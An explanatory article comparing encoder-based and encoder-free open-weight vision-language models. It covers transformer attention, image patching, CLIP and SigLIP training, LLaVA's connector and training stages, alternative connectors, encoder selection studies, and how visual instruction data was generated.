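# Open-weight vision-language models: image encoders versus pure decoder designs

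## How does a language model take in a picture?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. It can answer a question about a photograph or copy the total from a scanned invoice. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such a model into a visual encoder that turns the image into vectors, a language model that composes the answer, and a mechanism that lets the language model use those vectors. Most vision-language models follow this design, but since 2023 some developers have dropped the encoder and fed lightly processed pixels directly into the language model. Google DeepMind did so in 2026 with Gemma 4 12B, which anyone can download. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes the need for an encoder as an open question.

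### Tokens, embeddings and attention

The language models here are decoder-only transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that generated the translation. Later language models kept only the decoder. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the whole procedure in short pseudocode.

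A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words and word fragments such as "ing" or "pre". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up the token's embedding, a column of typically several thousand numbers in a large learned table. Without position information, the model would treat a sentence as an unordered collection of tokens, so the original transformer added a position vector to each embedding.

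The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. In the attention step, three learned matrices turn the vector at position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The output at position $i$ is a weighted average of values:

$$o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

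where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The better the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$, the more of $v_j$ flows into position $i$. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at each position into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, as a prediction of the next token. To generate text, the program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

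The attention mask determines which positions the two sums run over. In bidirectional attention they run over the whole sequence, while in causal attention they run only over positions up to and including $i$. Programmers implement the causal mask by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity before the exponential. Text generators use causal attention because the output at position $i$ then depends on nothing after $i$, so a single pass over a training text gives a prediction at every position without using the text being predicted.

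The choice between a causal and a bidirectional mask is less obvious for an image than for text. Unlike text, an image has no inherent order, so the model's designers have to impose one, usually row by row from the top left. With 256 image vectors in that order, a causal mask lets the top-left vector draw only on itself, while the bottom-right one can draw on all 256. A bidirectional mask lets every image vector draw on all 256. A question placed after the image can draw on every image vector under either mask.

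Only the table lookup in this procedure is specific to text. From the first layer on, the network processes vectors, whatever their origin. Phuong and Hutter mention Gato, a DeepMind model that captions images and controls a robot arm. It is an ordinary decoder in which separate embedding code for each kind of input replaces the lookup. Hugging Face's *Train Your Own Encoder-Free VLM in $100* (2026) shows how little programming this takes. The tutorial's code puts 256 copies of a placeholder token into the text sequence, looks up embeddings for everything, and then overwrites the 256 placeholder embeddings with vectors computed from the image. A vector that represents part of an image in this way is called a visual token. During training, the code scores the model only on its predictions of text, so the model never has to predict the next piece of the image.

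### From pixels to patches

The remaining problem is to make the vectors. Treating each pixel as a token would be far too expensive, because attention compares every position with every other and a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. The usual solution comes from Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, who introduced the vision transformer. They cut the image into square patches and treated each patch as a token. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, in patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels, gives

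$$N=\frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. A 224 by 224 image in 14-pixel patches has 16 patches along each side and therefore 256 in all. Each patch holds 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 588 numbers. The model strings these out into a list and multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a patch embedding of whatever length the transformer uses. At 448 by 448 pixels the same patch size gives 1,024 patches, and bidirectional attention has sixteen times as many pairs to compare.

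The model adds position vectors to the patch embeddings and passes them through a stack of transformer layers with bidirectional attention. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' ViT-Large has 24 such layers and 307 million parameters. Very little in the network is specific to images. The position vectors initially carry no information about which patches are neighbours, so the model has to learn the two-dimensional layout from data. The model also processes an extra "class" token alongside the patches and uses its final state as a summary of the whole image.

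The patch projection is a single matrix multiplication, and its output for a patch depends on that patch alone. The vector for a patch of brown fur contains no information about the ear two patches away. The transformer layers that follow relate the patches to one another. This difference is central to the dispute over encoders, because an encoder-based model runs those layers before the language model starts, while an encoder-free model stops after the projection and relies on the language model's own layers to relate the patches.

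### Training an encoder on captions

Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their network to sort images into labelled categories. Most encoders in vision-language models have instead learned from images paired with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) named this method CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and first trained a network to write the caption of each image. It learned slowly, which they attributed to the great variety of text that accompanies images online, so they switched to the easier task of matching each image to its caption.

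CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each turns its input into a single vector, and the training pulls the vectors of true pairs together while pushing those of mismatched pairs apart. In the notation of Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i=1}^{|B|}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

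Here $B$ is the batch, the set of pairs that the model processes together, and $|B|$ is the number of pairs. The vectors $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the image encoder's output for image $i$ and the text encoder's output for caption $i$, each scaled to length one. The dot product $x_i\cdot y_j$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The model learns the positive scale $t$. The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$ among all the captions in the batch, and the second is the probability of the right image for caption $i$.

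Suppose a batch holds two pairs, and an image has similarity 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with the other. CLIP's scale starts at about 14, which gives the right caption a probability of 81%. At 100, the ceiling that Radford and colleagues set, the same difference gives more than 99.99%. CLIP's actual batches had 32,768 pairs, so for each image the model had to pick out the correct caption from among 32,767 wrong ones.

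SigLIP, the variant that Zhai and colleagues proposed, drops the competition within the batch. It treats each combination of an image and a caption as a separate yes-or-no decision:

$$L_{\text{SigLIP}}=-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i=1}^{|B|}\sum_{j=1}^{|B|}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}$$

The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 if image $i$ and caption $j$ belong together and −1 if they do not, and $b$ is a learned bias. (The plus sign before $b$ follows the paper's pseudocode; its printed formula reverses the sign.) The bias is there because nearly all combinations are mismatches. Zhai and colleagues start $t$ at 10 and $b$ at −10, so an untrained model gives an unrelated pair a probability of about 0.00005 of belonging together. No term needs a sum over the whole batch, which makes the loss easier to split across many chips. The encoder has to learn much the same thing as in CLIP.

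Both losses reward whatever distinguishes one caption from the others in the batch. If a photograph shows a dog on a beach and its caption mentions both, an encoder that registers "dog" and "beach" can match it to the right caption over nearly all the others. Counting the boats on the horizon, which the caption leaves out, doesn't improve the match. Even details that the caption includes may help little. If the encoder loses track of whether the dog is to the left or right of a chair, the loss increases only when a caption with the opposite arrangement turns up in the same batch, which must be rare in a random draw from the web. *Let ViT Speak* (Fang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that contrastive training concentrates on global alignment between image and text, while a language model learns by predicting one token after another.

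Another mismatch is that the losses score one summary vector per image, whereas a vision-language model usually takes the vectors of the individual patches. Contrastive training shapes these patch vectors only indirectly. *CogVLM* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) removed the last layer of its encoder because that layer specialises in gathering information into the summary vector.

A contrastive encoder can still capture detail. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP learned to read text in images and to guess where a photograph was taken, although nobody trained it specifically for either. The captions seem to explain some of this. As the title of *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) suggests, web captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture, so an encoder that spots those words can easily match the picture to its caption.

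### Four designs

The designs differ in how much of this machinery they put between the pixels and the language model.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which joins a pretrained CLIP encoder to Vicuna, a pretrained chat model. The only new part is a connector, a small trained module that maps the encoder's outputs into the language model's embedding space. In LLaVA, the connector is a single matrix.

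CogVLM also has a pretrained encoder, a connector and a language model, Vicuna, but it adds a second set of attention and feed-forward weights to every layer of Vicuna, for visual tokens only. These weights start as copies of the language model's own.

Adept's Fuyu has no image encoder. According to the company's *Fuyu-8B Model Card*, a linear projection feeds image patches directly into the first layer of the decoder. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) points out one advantage of this design, which is that the language model receives the full content of the image. A linear projection need not lose anything if its output vector is at least as long as the patch's list of pixel values, whereas an encoder may already have discarded information that its training did not reward.

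Chameleon, which Meta released in 2024, represents an image as discrete tokens. A pretrained image tokenizer replaces each region with the closest entry in a learned codebook, and the model looks up an embedding for that entry's number, just as it does for a text token. Because images and text are then both sequences of discrete tokens, one next-token objective can cover both, as *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) describes. Any detail the codebook cannot express is lost before the language model processes the image.

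| Model | What enters the language model | Pretrained parts | New parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Encoder outputs, through a connector | CLIP encoder, Vicuna | Connector (one matrix) |
| CogVLM | Encoder outputs, through a connector | EVA2-CLIP-E encoder, Vicuna | Connector (two layers), vision-only weights in every layer |
| Fuyu | Linearly projected patches | No vision component; Adept's model card does not give the decoder's starting point | Patch projection |
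| Chameleon | Discrete image codes | Image tokenizer | Transformer trained on text and image codes together |

Authors disagree about whether discrete-token models such as Chameleon are encoder-free. *Breaking the Encoder Barrier for Seamless Video-Language Understanding* (2025) and *BREEN* (2025) both count Chameleon as encoder-free. Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, put discrete-token models in a separate family and reserve "encoder-free" for models such as Fuyu. The narrower usage is more helpful because an image tokenizer is a trained network that processes the picture before the language model does.

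The attention mask is a separate choice. CogVLM and Fuyu use causal attention for both visual and text tokens, while Brown and colleagues' models use causal attention for text and bidirectional attention within an image.

Brown and colleagues also point out that "using an encoder" combines three decisions: to bring in visual knowledge from earlier training, to add parameters that only visual tokens use, and to place those parameters before the point where image and text first interact. LLaVA's design includes all three, and Fuyu's includes none. CogVLM's includes all three and adds more vision-only parameters after that point, inside the language model. If LLaVA beat Fuyu on some test, any of the three might be responsible.

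### What "open-weight" covers

A model is open-weight if anyone can download its trained parameters. Its training data and code may still be private, and its licence may restrict use. Liu and colleagues published LLaVA's instruction data and code along with its weights. Radford and colleagues released CLIP's code and weights but kept the 400 million training pairs private. In October 2023, Adept announced that it was "open-sourcing" Fuyu-8B, which it described as a small version of the model behind its product, but the licence forbids commercial use.

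Even with only the weights, a researcher can run the model on a chosen image, record the vectors at every layer, change some of them and see how the answer changes. A paid interface that returns only text doesn't allow this. Ogata and Nakashima trained simple classifiers on the image vectors at each layer of Fuyu, Chameleon, LLaVA-1.5 and several other models, to find where the identity of an object becomes readable. In Chameleon and Gemma 4 12B, they also added random noise to those vectors, one layer at a time, to find the depth after which the answer no longer depends on them. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) reports similar interventions on Fuyu-8B and on LLaVA-1.5, where one test replaced every visual token with the average of them all.

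Downloaded models are less useful for deciding which design is better. LLaVA and Fuyu differ in their language models, training data and training compute, as well as in whether they have an image encoder, so any of these could explain a gap between their scores. Brown and colleagues therefore trained every model from scratch on the same data, including its language model, and varied only how the image enters the model.

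## How does LLaVA connect an image encoder to a language model?

LLaVA connects CLIP, an image encoder, to Vicuna, a language model that was trained separately. Vicuna can't use CLIP's vectors directly because they have the wrong length and are unrelated to its word embeddings, so a connector has to convert them into a form Vicuna can use.

### One image through the original model

In one of Liu and colleagues' demonstrations of LLaVA, the user asks what is unusual about a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a vehicle in city traffic. CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder takes the photograph at 224 by 224 pixels and produces 256 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each. LLaVA uses these vectors but not CLIP's summary vector.

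With the patch vectors as the columns of a matrix $Z_v$, the connector is a single multiplication:

$$H_v=W Z_v,\qquad Z_v\in\mathbb{R}^{1024\times 256},\quad W\in\mathbb{R}^{4096\times 1024},\quad H_v\in\mathbb{R}^{4096\times 256}$$

Word embeddings have length 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and 5,120 in the 13-billion version. For the 7-billion version, $W$ therefore holds about 4.2 million numbers, less than a thousandth of the language model's parameters. $W$ is applied to each patch separately, so the layers of CLIP or Vicuna have to relate the iron to the vehicle.

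The 256 columns of $H_v$ are the visual tokens. They have the length of word embeddings but need not match the embedding of any actual word. LLaVA places them in the user's turn next to the question, and Vicuna generates the answer one token at a time:

$$p(X_a\mid X_v,X_q)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p_\theta(x_i\mid X_v,X_q,x_{<i})$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $X_q$ is the question, and $X_a$ is the answer, whose tokens are $x_1$ to $x_L$. The weights being trained are $\theta$. For the ironing photograph, LLaVA answered that people usually iron at home and that doing it on the back of a minivan could be unsafe. If the user asks a follow-up question, the program adds only text, since the visual tokens are already in the sequence.

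CLIP processes the image without access to the question, so it produces the same 256 vectors whatever the user asks. If the image comes before the question, Vicuna's causal mask also prevents the visual tokens from attending to the question inside the language model. During training, Liu and colleagues randomly put the image before or after the first question.

"Visual Instruction Tuning", the paper that introduced LLaVA, also compares two of CLIP's layers on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. LLaVA reached 90.92% accuracy with vectors from the layer before the last, and 89.96% with vectors from the last layer. The paper suggests that the last layer may concentrate on global properties of the image.

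### Two stages of training

$W$ starts out random, so at first the visual tokens are noise to Vicuna. Liu and colleagues therefore trained $W$ alone before training Vicuna. In this alignment stage, they kept CLIP and Vicuna frozen and used 595,000 image-caption pairs, each with a request to describe the image briefly. The error in Vicuna's predicted caption still passes backwards through the frozen layers to the visual tokens and then to $W$. One pass through the data in batches of 128 takes about 4,650 updates.

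The second stage, visual instruction tuning, trained $W$ and Vicuna together for three passes over 158,000 samples of questions, requests and answers about images. The learning rate was a hundredth of its earlier value, and CLIP remained frozen throughout.

Skipping the alignment stage lowered accuracy on ScienceQA from 90.92% to 85.81%. Liu and colleagues concluded that the stage helps preserve what the language model already knows. However, ScienceQA is a weak test of vision, because text-only GPT-4 reached 82.69% on it without images.

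Vicuna may not need to change much. The survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) reports that training only the projection was enough for LLaVA's chat demonstration, although it took longer. A linear map can evidently put much of CLIP's output into a form that an unmodified language model can use.

### What LLaVA-1.5 changed

In October 2023, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, presented LLaVA-1.5. It replaced the single matrix with a two-layer network,

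$$H_v=W_2\,\sigma(W_1 Z_v)$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. For the 7-billion model this raises the connector to about 21 million weights. It still handles each patch on its own. LLaVA-1.5 also switched to a version of CLIP that accepts images of 336 by 336 pixels, which raises the number of visual tokens from 256 to 576.

The paper adds the changes one at a time and measures performance on three benchmarks. GQA has short-answer questions about photographs, MME has yes-or-no questions about what an image contains, and MM-Vet has open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 grades.

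| Model after each addition | GQA | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA, 7B | – | 809.6 | 25.5 |
| Short-answer questions (VQA-v2) | 47.0 | 1197.0 | 27.7 |
| Prompt that specifies the answer's format | 46.8 | 1323.8 | 26.3 |
| Two-layer connector | 47.3 | 1355.2 | 27.8 |
| Outside-knowledge and text-reading questions | 50.0 | 1377.6 | 29.6 |
| Questions about image regions | 50.3 | 1426.5 | 30.8 |
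| 336-pixel input | 51.4 | 1450 | 30.3 |
| GQA's own training questions | 62.0 | 1469.2 | 30.7 |
| Text-only conversations (ShareGPT) | 62.0 | 1510.7 | 31.1 |
| 13B language model | 63.3 | 1531.3 | 36.1 |

The two architectural changes account for a small part of the improvement. On MME, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 701 points, of which the connector contributed 31 and the larger input 24. The rest came from training data and prompts. Adding the changes in a different order might alter these figures, but it would hardly make the connector the main cause. The largest gain on MM-Vet came from the bigger language model.

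Training LLaVA-1.5 on eight A100 graphics processors took about 6 hours for alignment and 20 for instruction tuning, or about 208 GPU-hours. This was about twice as long as for the original LLaVA, because the input was larger. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general image understanding, rose from 38.7 to 64.3. Its F1 score on a test for mentions of objects that are not in the image rose from 76.3 to 87.3. These scores are now outdated, but many later experiments on encoders and connectors still use LLaVA-1.5's data and training procedure.

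### Other ways to connect an encoder

LLaVA's connector keeps one visual token for every patch, while BLIP-2, a 2023 model from Salesforce, passes only 32 to the language model. Its connector, the Q-Former, has 32 learned query vectors, which are the same for every image. Each query produces one token by using attention to compute a weighted mixture of the encoder's patch vectors. This keeps the sequence short, but any detail that none of the queries captures is lost, and the visual tokens no longer correspond to fixed places in the image. BLIP-2's Q-Former also processes the image without access to the question, which its successor, InstructBLIP, adds as an input.

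The Q-Former has about 188 million parameters and needs much more training than a matrix. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP trained it on 129 million image-text pairs, while LLaVA-1.5's alignment stage used 558,000. With a Q-Former, the language model can stay frozen, but Liu and colleagues saw a drawback in this. Because InstructBLIP tuned only the Q-Former on questions with short answers, the Q-Former's few output vectors had to control the length of the language model's reply. When asked to explain in detail whether the ironing scene was unusual, InstructBLIP answered "yes".

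Flamingo, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, keeps the image out of the text sequence altogether. It condenses the encoder's output into 64 vectors and inserts new cross-attention layers between the frozen layers of the language model. In such a layer, the queries come from the text and the keys and values from the image:

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\tanh(a)\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j$$

The vector $x_i$ belongs to text position $i$, and $v_j$ comes from image vector $j$. The learned number $a$ starts at zero, so at first the new layers don't change the language model's output. As $a$ moves away from zero, information from the image enters the text positions. The sequence doesn't get longer, but the added layers are large. IDEFICS-80B, an open model of the same type, has billions of trainable parameters for connecting the image encoder to the language model.

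A simpler way to use fewer tokens is to merge neighbouring patches. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) joins the vectors of each two-by-two block of patches end to end and passes the result through a two-layer network. This cuts the number of visual tokens to a quarter. Joining four vectors of 1,024 numbers gives one of 4,096, so this step keeps every number, whereas averaging would lose the differences between the four patches.

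| Connector | Vectors from 576 patches | Detail kept | What developers must train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix or two-layer network (LLaVA) | 576 visual tokens | One token for every patch | 4 to 21 million new weights; usually the language model too |
| Learned queries (BLIP-2) | 32 visual tokens | Whatever the queries collect | About 188 million weights; the language model can stay frozen |
| Cross-attention (Flamingo) | None in the sequence, 64 beside it | Whatever the 64 vectors hold, available at many layers | A condensing module and new layers throughout the language model |
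| Merging two-by-two blocks (LLaVA-OneVision-1.5) | 144 visual tokens | One token for every four patches | A two-layer network; usually the language model too |

Using fewer tokens per image hurts performance more on some tasks than on others. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) varied the number of image tokens in a Google model that turns text, images and other inputs into single vectors for search. The model pools the encoder's output down to a chosen number of tokens and then applies a linear connector. With 70, 280 and 560 tokens per image, it scored 51.6, 63.4 and 67.6 on visual documents such as PDFs and slides. On ordinary images it scored 50.9, 55.2 and 55.2, so going from 280 to 560 tokens improved only the document score.

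Comparisons between whole models favour LLaVA's simple connector. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 64.3 on MMBench, against 54.5 for IDEFICS-80B. A 7-billion-parameter LLaVA using 224-pixel images and only part of InstructBLIP's instruction data also beat the 14-billion-parameter InstructBLIP on GQA, MME and MM-Vet. These comparisons don't isolate the connector's effect, because the models use different language models and LLaVA's developers tuned the whole language model while InstructBLIP's did not. They do show that a model can score well without a complex connector.

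### Choosing an encoder

LLaVA's encoder is easy to replace because only the connector has to fit the new encoder's vectors. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 frozen encoders with three language models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, trained all 210 combinations on LLaVA-1.5's data, and averaged their scores over 11 benchmarks.

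Each of the three language models did best with a different image encoder. Qwen3 (54.56) and Qwen2.5 (54.97) had their best results with versions of SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, that differed in size and input resolution. SmolLM2 (45.93) did best with MetaCLIP 2, a later encoder of the CLIP type.

The original LLaVA's CLIP encoder scored 49.76 with Qwen2.5, about five points below the top-scoring encoder. Some of that gap comes from resolution, because the top-scoring encoder takes 512-pixel images and this CLIP takes 224-pixel ones. A SigLIP 2 encoder with the same input size and patch size as CLIP, and therefore the same 256 visual tokens, scored 53.0. With Qwen3, replacing CLIP with this SigLIP 2 encoder raised the score by only 1.3 points.

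The type of pretraining made a larger difference. The 46 highest-scoring combinations all use encoders trained on images with text, although only 43 of the 70 encoders were trained that way. The best encoder trained on images alone was Pixio, which learned by reconstructing pixels. With Qwen2.5, it scored 54.0 on GQA, compared with 51.3 for the original CLIP. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, Pixio scored 11.2 and CLIP scored 32.6. Caption training probably explains much of CLIP's lead on TextVQA, because it rewards recognizing words in images.

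How well an encoder classifies images is a poor guide to how well it will work in a vision-language model, though developers who can't afford to train dozens of models often rank encoders this way. Yang and colleagues found rank correlations of only 0.48 to 0.60 between classification tests and the finished models' scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. They propose a measure that takes the language model into account. For each captioned image, it finds the images that the encoder places nearest to that image and the captions that the language model places nearest to its caption, then counts how many belong to the same pairs. This measure raises the correlation to between 0.82 and 0.90, and computing it doesn't require training a combined model.

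### Freezing or updating the encoder

Keeping the encoder frozen saves memory and preserves what it has learned, which made sense for LLaVA with its 158,000 instruction samples. It also prevents the encoder from learning to represent details that its caption training led it to discard.

Schechter Vera and colleagues trained EmbeddingGemma 2 twice from the same checkpoint, once with a frozen image encoder and once with a trainable one. The trainable encoder raised the overall score from 48.18 to 52.27, with a gain of almost six points on images and less than two on documents. Their model produces vectors for search and has a small 271-million-parameter transformer after the encoder. A larger language model might compensate better for a frozen encoder. The researchers describe the published comparisons for models that answer in text as mixed.

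In *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5*, an encoder called RICE-ViT was trained together with a 3-billion-parameter language model, then transferred to a new model built on Qwen2.5-7B. Compared with the original RICE-ViT in the same set-up, the updated encoder raised the average score on seven text-reading benchmarks from 61.1 to 64.8, and on seven general ones from 70.8 to 73.4. The score on OCRBench, a test of text recognition, rose from 60.7 to 73.3, while the score on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, slipped from 87.4 to 87.1. The updated encoder had also trained on tens of millions more images, which a frozen encoder could not have learned from, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of joint training from that of more data.

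### Using several encoders at once

Encoders with different training may capture different information, so some developers combine them. In Eagle-X5, five encoders process the same image, and the model joins their vectors end to end at each position. The number of visual tokens stays the same, but each vector grows to as many as 7,680 numbers. A two-layer connector then maps each vector to the 4,096 numbers that Vicuna-7B takes.

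In *Beyond Encoder Accumulation*, Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of the 31 possible combinations of these five encoders, using about 20,000 GPU-hours. The best single encoder, the convolutional network ConvNeXt, averaged 61.30 over 16 benchmarks. Adding CLIP raised this to 62.28. The model with all five encoders averaged 62.54 and ran at about half the speed of the model with ConvNeXt alone.

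Pairing ConvNeXt with CLIP worked better than pairing it with EVA-02, although EVA-02 ranked second on its own and CLIP third. Ding and colleagues infer that a second encoder should overlap as little as possible with the first. They trained each set of encoders only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance. ConvNeXt also received larger images than CLIP (1,024 pixels versus 448), which may explain some of ConvNeXt's lead. The finding that the last three encoders added little is better supported.

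### The current open models

Later LLaVA models keep the three-part structure but change nearly everything inside it. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* replaces CLIP with RICE-ViT and Vicuna with Qwen3. RICE-ViT was trained on 450 million images and 2.4 billion regions within them, and it accepts images of varying size. As in LLaVA, training begins with the connector alone, on 558,000 image-text pairs. All the weights, including the encoder's, are then trained on 85 million captioned images, followed by instruction data. The 85-million-image stage took 3.7 days on 128 A800 GPUs, or about 11,400 GPU-hours, more than fifty times as many as LLaVA-1.5's entire training. The developers put the budget at $16,000 and released the data, code and weights.

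The 8-billion-parameter version beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 18 of 27 benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter version beat Qwen2.5-VL-3B on all 27, but it has a newer language model. When the developers trained a version on the same language model, Qwen2.5-3B, it scored higher on 17. The training recipe therefore seems to account for part of the 4-billion-parameter version's advantage, but not all of it.

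The newest fully open member of the LLaVA family is *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026), whose main additions are for video. It still has an encoder, a two-layer connector and a language model, Qwen3-8B. It merges patches, so a 392-by-392-pixel frame becomes 196 visual tokens. For long videos, it can use data in the compressed file to find where the picture changes and assign more of its tokens there.

The new model averages 62.5 over 18 video benchmarks, against 58.2 for Qwen3-VL-8B. That 4.3-point lead falls to about 1.9 points without JumpScore, a test of timing skipping-rope jumps that the model's developers created. The new model also leads on 11 tests of spatial reasoning, by 63.5 to 58.2. On still images and documents it averages 79.7, slightly behind Qwen3-VL-8B at 80.7 and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 at 80.0. It is weakest on dense text, scoring 74.4 on questions about infographics, against 83.4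 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

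## How are these models taught to hold a conversation about an image?

LLaVA connects an image encoder to Vicuna, but it needed visual instruction tuning to converse well about images. On a test of open-ended questions about photographs, it earned 21.5% of a reference system's rating before this tuning and 85.1% after it, with no change in architecture.

### Instruction data from a model that saw no images

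Few conversations about images existed in early 2023, and having people write them was slow. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write them, using a version that accepted only text. No strong model that accepted images was publicly available, according to *Multimodal Foundation Models*, so they described each image to GPT-4 in text. The images came from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs for which people had written captions and drawn boxes around the objects. Each box has a label and four numbers for the positions of its edges.

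Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 five captions and twelve bounding boxes for a photograph of people loading luggage into a black SUV in an underground car park. They told it to write as if it were looking at the picture and to include only questions with definite answers. The only human annotation they added was a few manually written examples of each type of output.

GPT-4 produced 158,000 samples about some 80,000 images:

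- 58,000 conversations, with questions about the kinds, number, actions and positions of objects;
- 23,000 detailed descriptions;
- 77,000 reasoning questions with long answers, such as what challenges the people with the SUV face.

Liu and colleagues also tried ChatGPT, but GPT-4 wrote better samples, particularly about spatial relations. ChatGPT handled box coordinates poorly.

GPT-4 couldn't check its text against the picture, and errors got into the data. In the SUV example, the boxes for one backpack and one suitcase almost coincide, so they probably mark the same bag, but GPT-4 still described two backpacks and two suitcases. It also placed another car behind the SUV and to the left, although the boxes for all the other cars start near the SUV's right edge or farther right.

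Later developers tried to remove such errors. Wang and colleagues corrected LLaVA's data by hand before using it for CogVLM. *To See is to Believe* (2023) describes a new dataset written by GPT-4V. Because this version of GPT-4 accepts images, the questions and answers could include details missing from the captions.

### What each kind of data contributes

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA on different subsets of the data and tested it on 30 COCO images, with one question of each kind per image. Text-only GPT-4 wrote reference answers from the captions and boxes, then rated both its own answers and LLaVA's from 1 to 10. LLaVA's score is its rating as a percentage of GPT-4's.

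| Training data | Conversation | Description | Reasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 83.1 | 75.3 | 96.5 | 85.1 |
| Descriptions and reasoning only | 81.5 | 73.3 | 90.8 | 81.9 |
| Conversations, 5% of descriptions, 10% of reasoning | 81.0 | 68.4 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Conversations only | 76.5 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 73.8 |
| No instruction tuning | 22.0 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 21.5 |

Training on conversations alone produced most of the improvement. Adding roughly 9,000 descriptions and reasoning samples raised the overall score by another 6.7 points. The model trained without any conversations scored higher on conversation questions than the conversation-only model, though it had 100,000 training samples rather than 58,000. The test had only 90 questions and the judge never saw the images, so differences of a point or two mean little.

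### One training example, step by step

In GPT-4's conversation about the SUV, the user asks what type of vehicle the image shows, where it is parked, and what the people are doing. LLaVA's training code puts the whole conversation into one sequence. The sequence begins with a system message, a general text instruction. The user's first turn follows and contains the 256 visual tokens and the first question. The answer, that the vehicle is a black SUV, comes next, followed by a marker that ends the turn. The other questions and answers follow in the same format but contain only text.

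The second question mentions only "the vehicle". Through attention, the model can use the first answer to identify the vehicle and the visual tokens to locate it, without a separate memory.

The loss covers only part of the sequence:

$$L=-\sum_i m_i\log p_\theta(x_i\mid X_v,x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the text token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ is all the text before it, and $X_v$ is the image. The mask $m_i$ is 1 for the tokens of the three answers and for the stop marker after each, and 0 for everything else, so LLaVA learns to write answers but not questions. The loss includes the stop markers so that the model learns when to end its turn. Otherwise it might go on to write the user's next question.

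All three answers contribute to the loss in a single pass. When the model predicts the third, its context contains the first two exactly as GPT-4 wrote them. In a real conversation, the context contains the model's own earlier answers, so a mistake can persist. In one of Liu and colleagues' demonstrations, a user showed LLaVA an open refrigerator and asked what to cook. LLaVA suggested a fruit salad of strawberries, blueberries and carrots. When the user asked for the recipe, LLaVA included a large grated carrot in the ingredients.

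### LLaVA, CogVLM and Fuyu as conversation partners

LLaVA started with an advantage because its language model, Vicuna, was already a chat model. Visual instruction tuning then taught LLaVA to apply that ability to images. BLIP-2, which had no such tuning, answered a question about an image of a man ironing on a vehicle with "a man is sitting on the back of a yellow cab".

Wang and colleagues released a separate chat version of CogVLM, tuned on a corrected version of LLaVA's data, two other dialogue datasets and several collections of questions with short answers. When the training answer was short, the prompt asked for a "short answer", so that the model could learn to give both short and conversational replies. CogVLM-Chat scored 77.8 on LLaVA's benchmark of open-ended questions, against 60.7 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Both started from a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, but CogVLM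 also had a much larger image encoder and was pretrained on 1.5 billion image-text pairs, so its vision-only weights may explain little of the gap.

Adept released Fuyu-8B as a base model, without further fine-tuning, and told users to expect to fine-tune it themselves. *EVEv2* (2025) lists a score of 10.7 for Fuyu on MMBench, against 64.3 for LLaVA-1.5. But in the same table, Fuyu leads by 64.5 to 54.8 on AI2D, which tests questions about diagrams. Poor vision alone is unlikely to explain this pattern. Fuyu probably lost many points on MMBench because it had not learned to follow the test's instructions.

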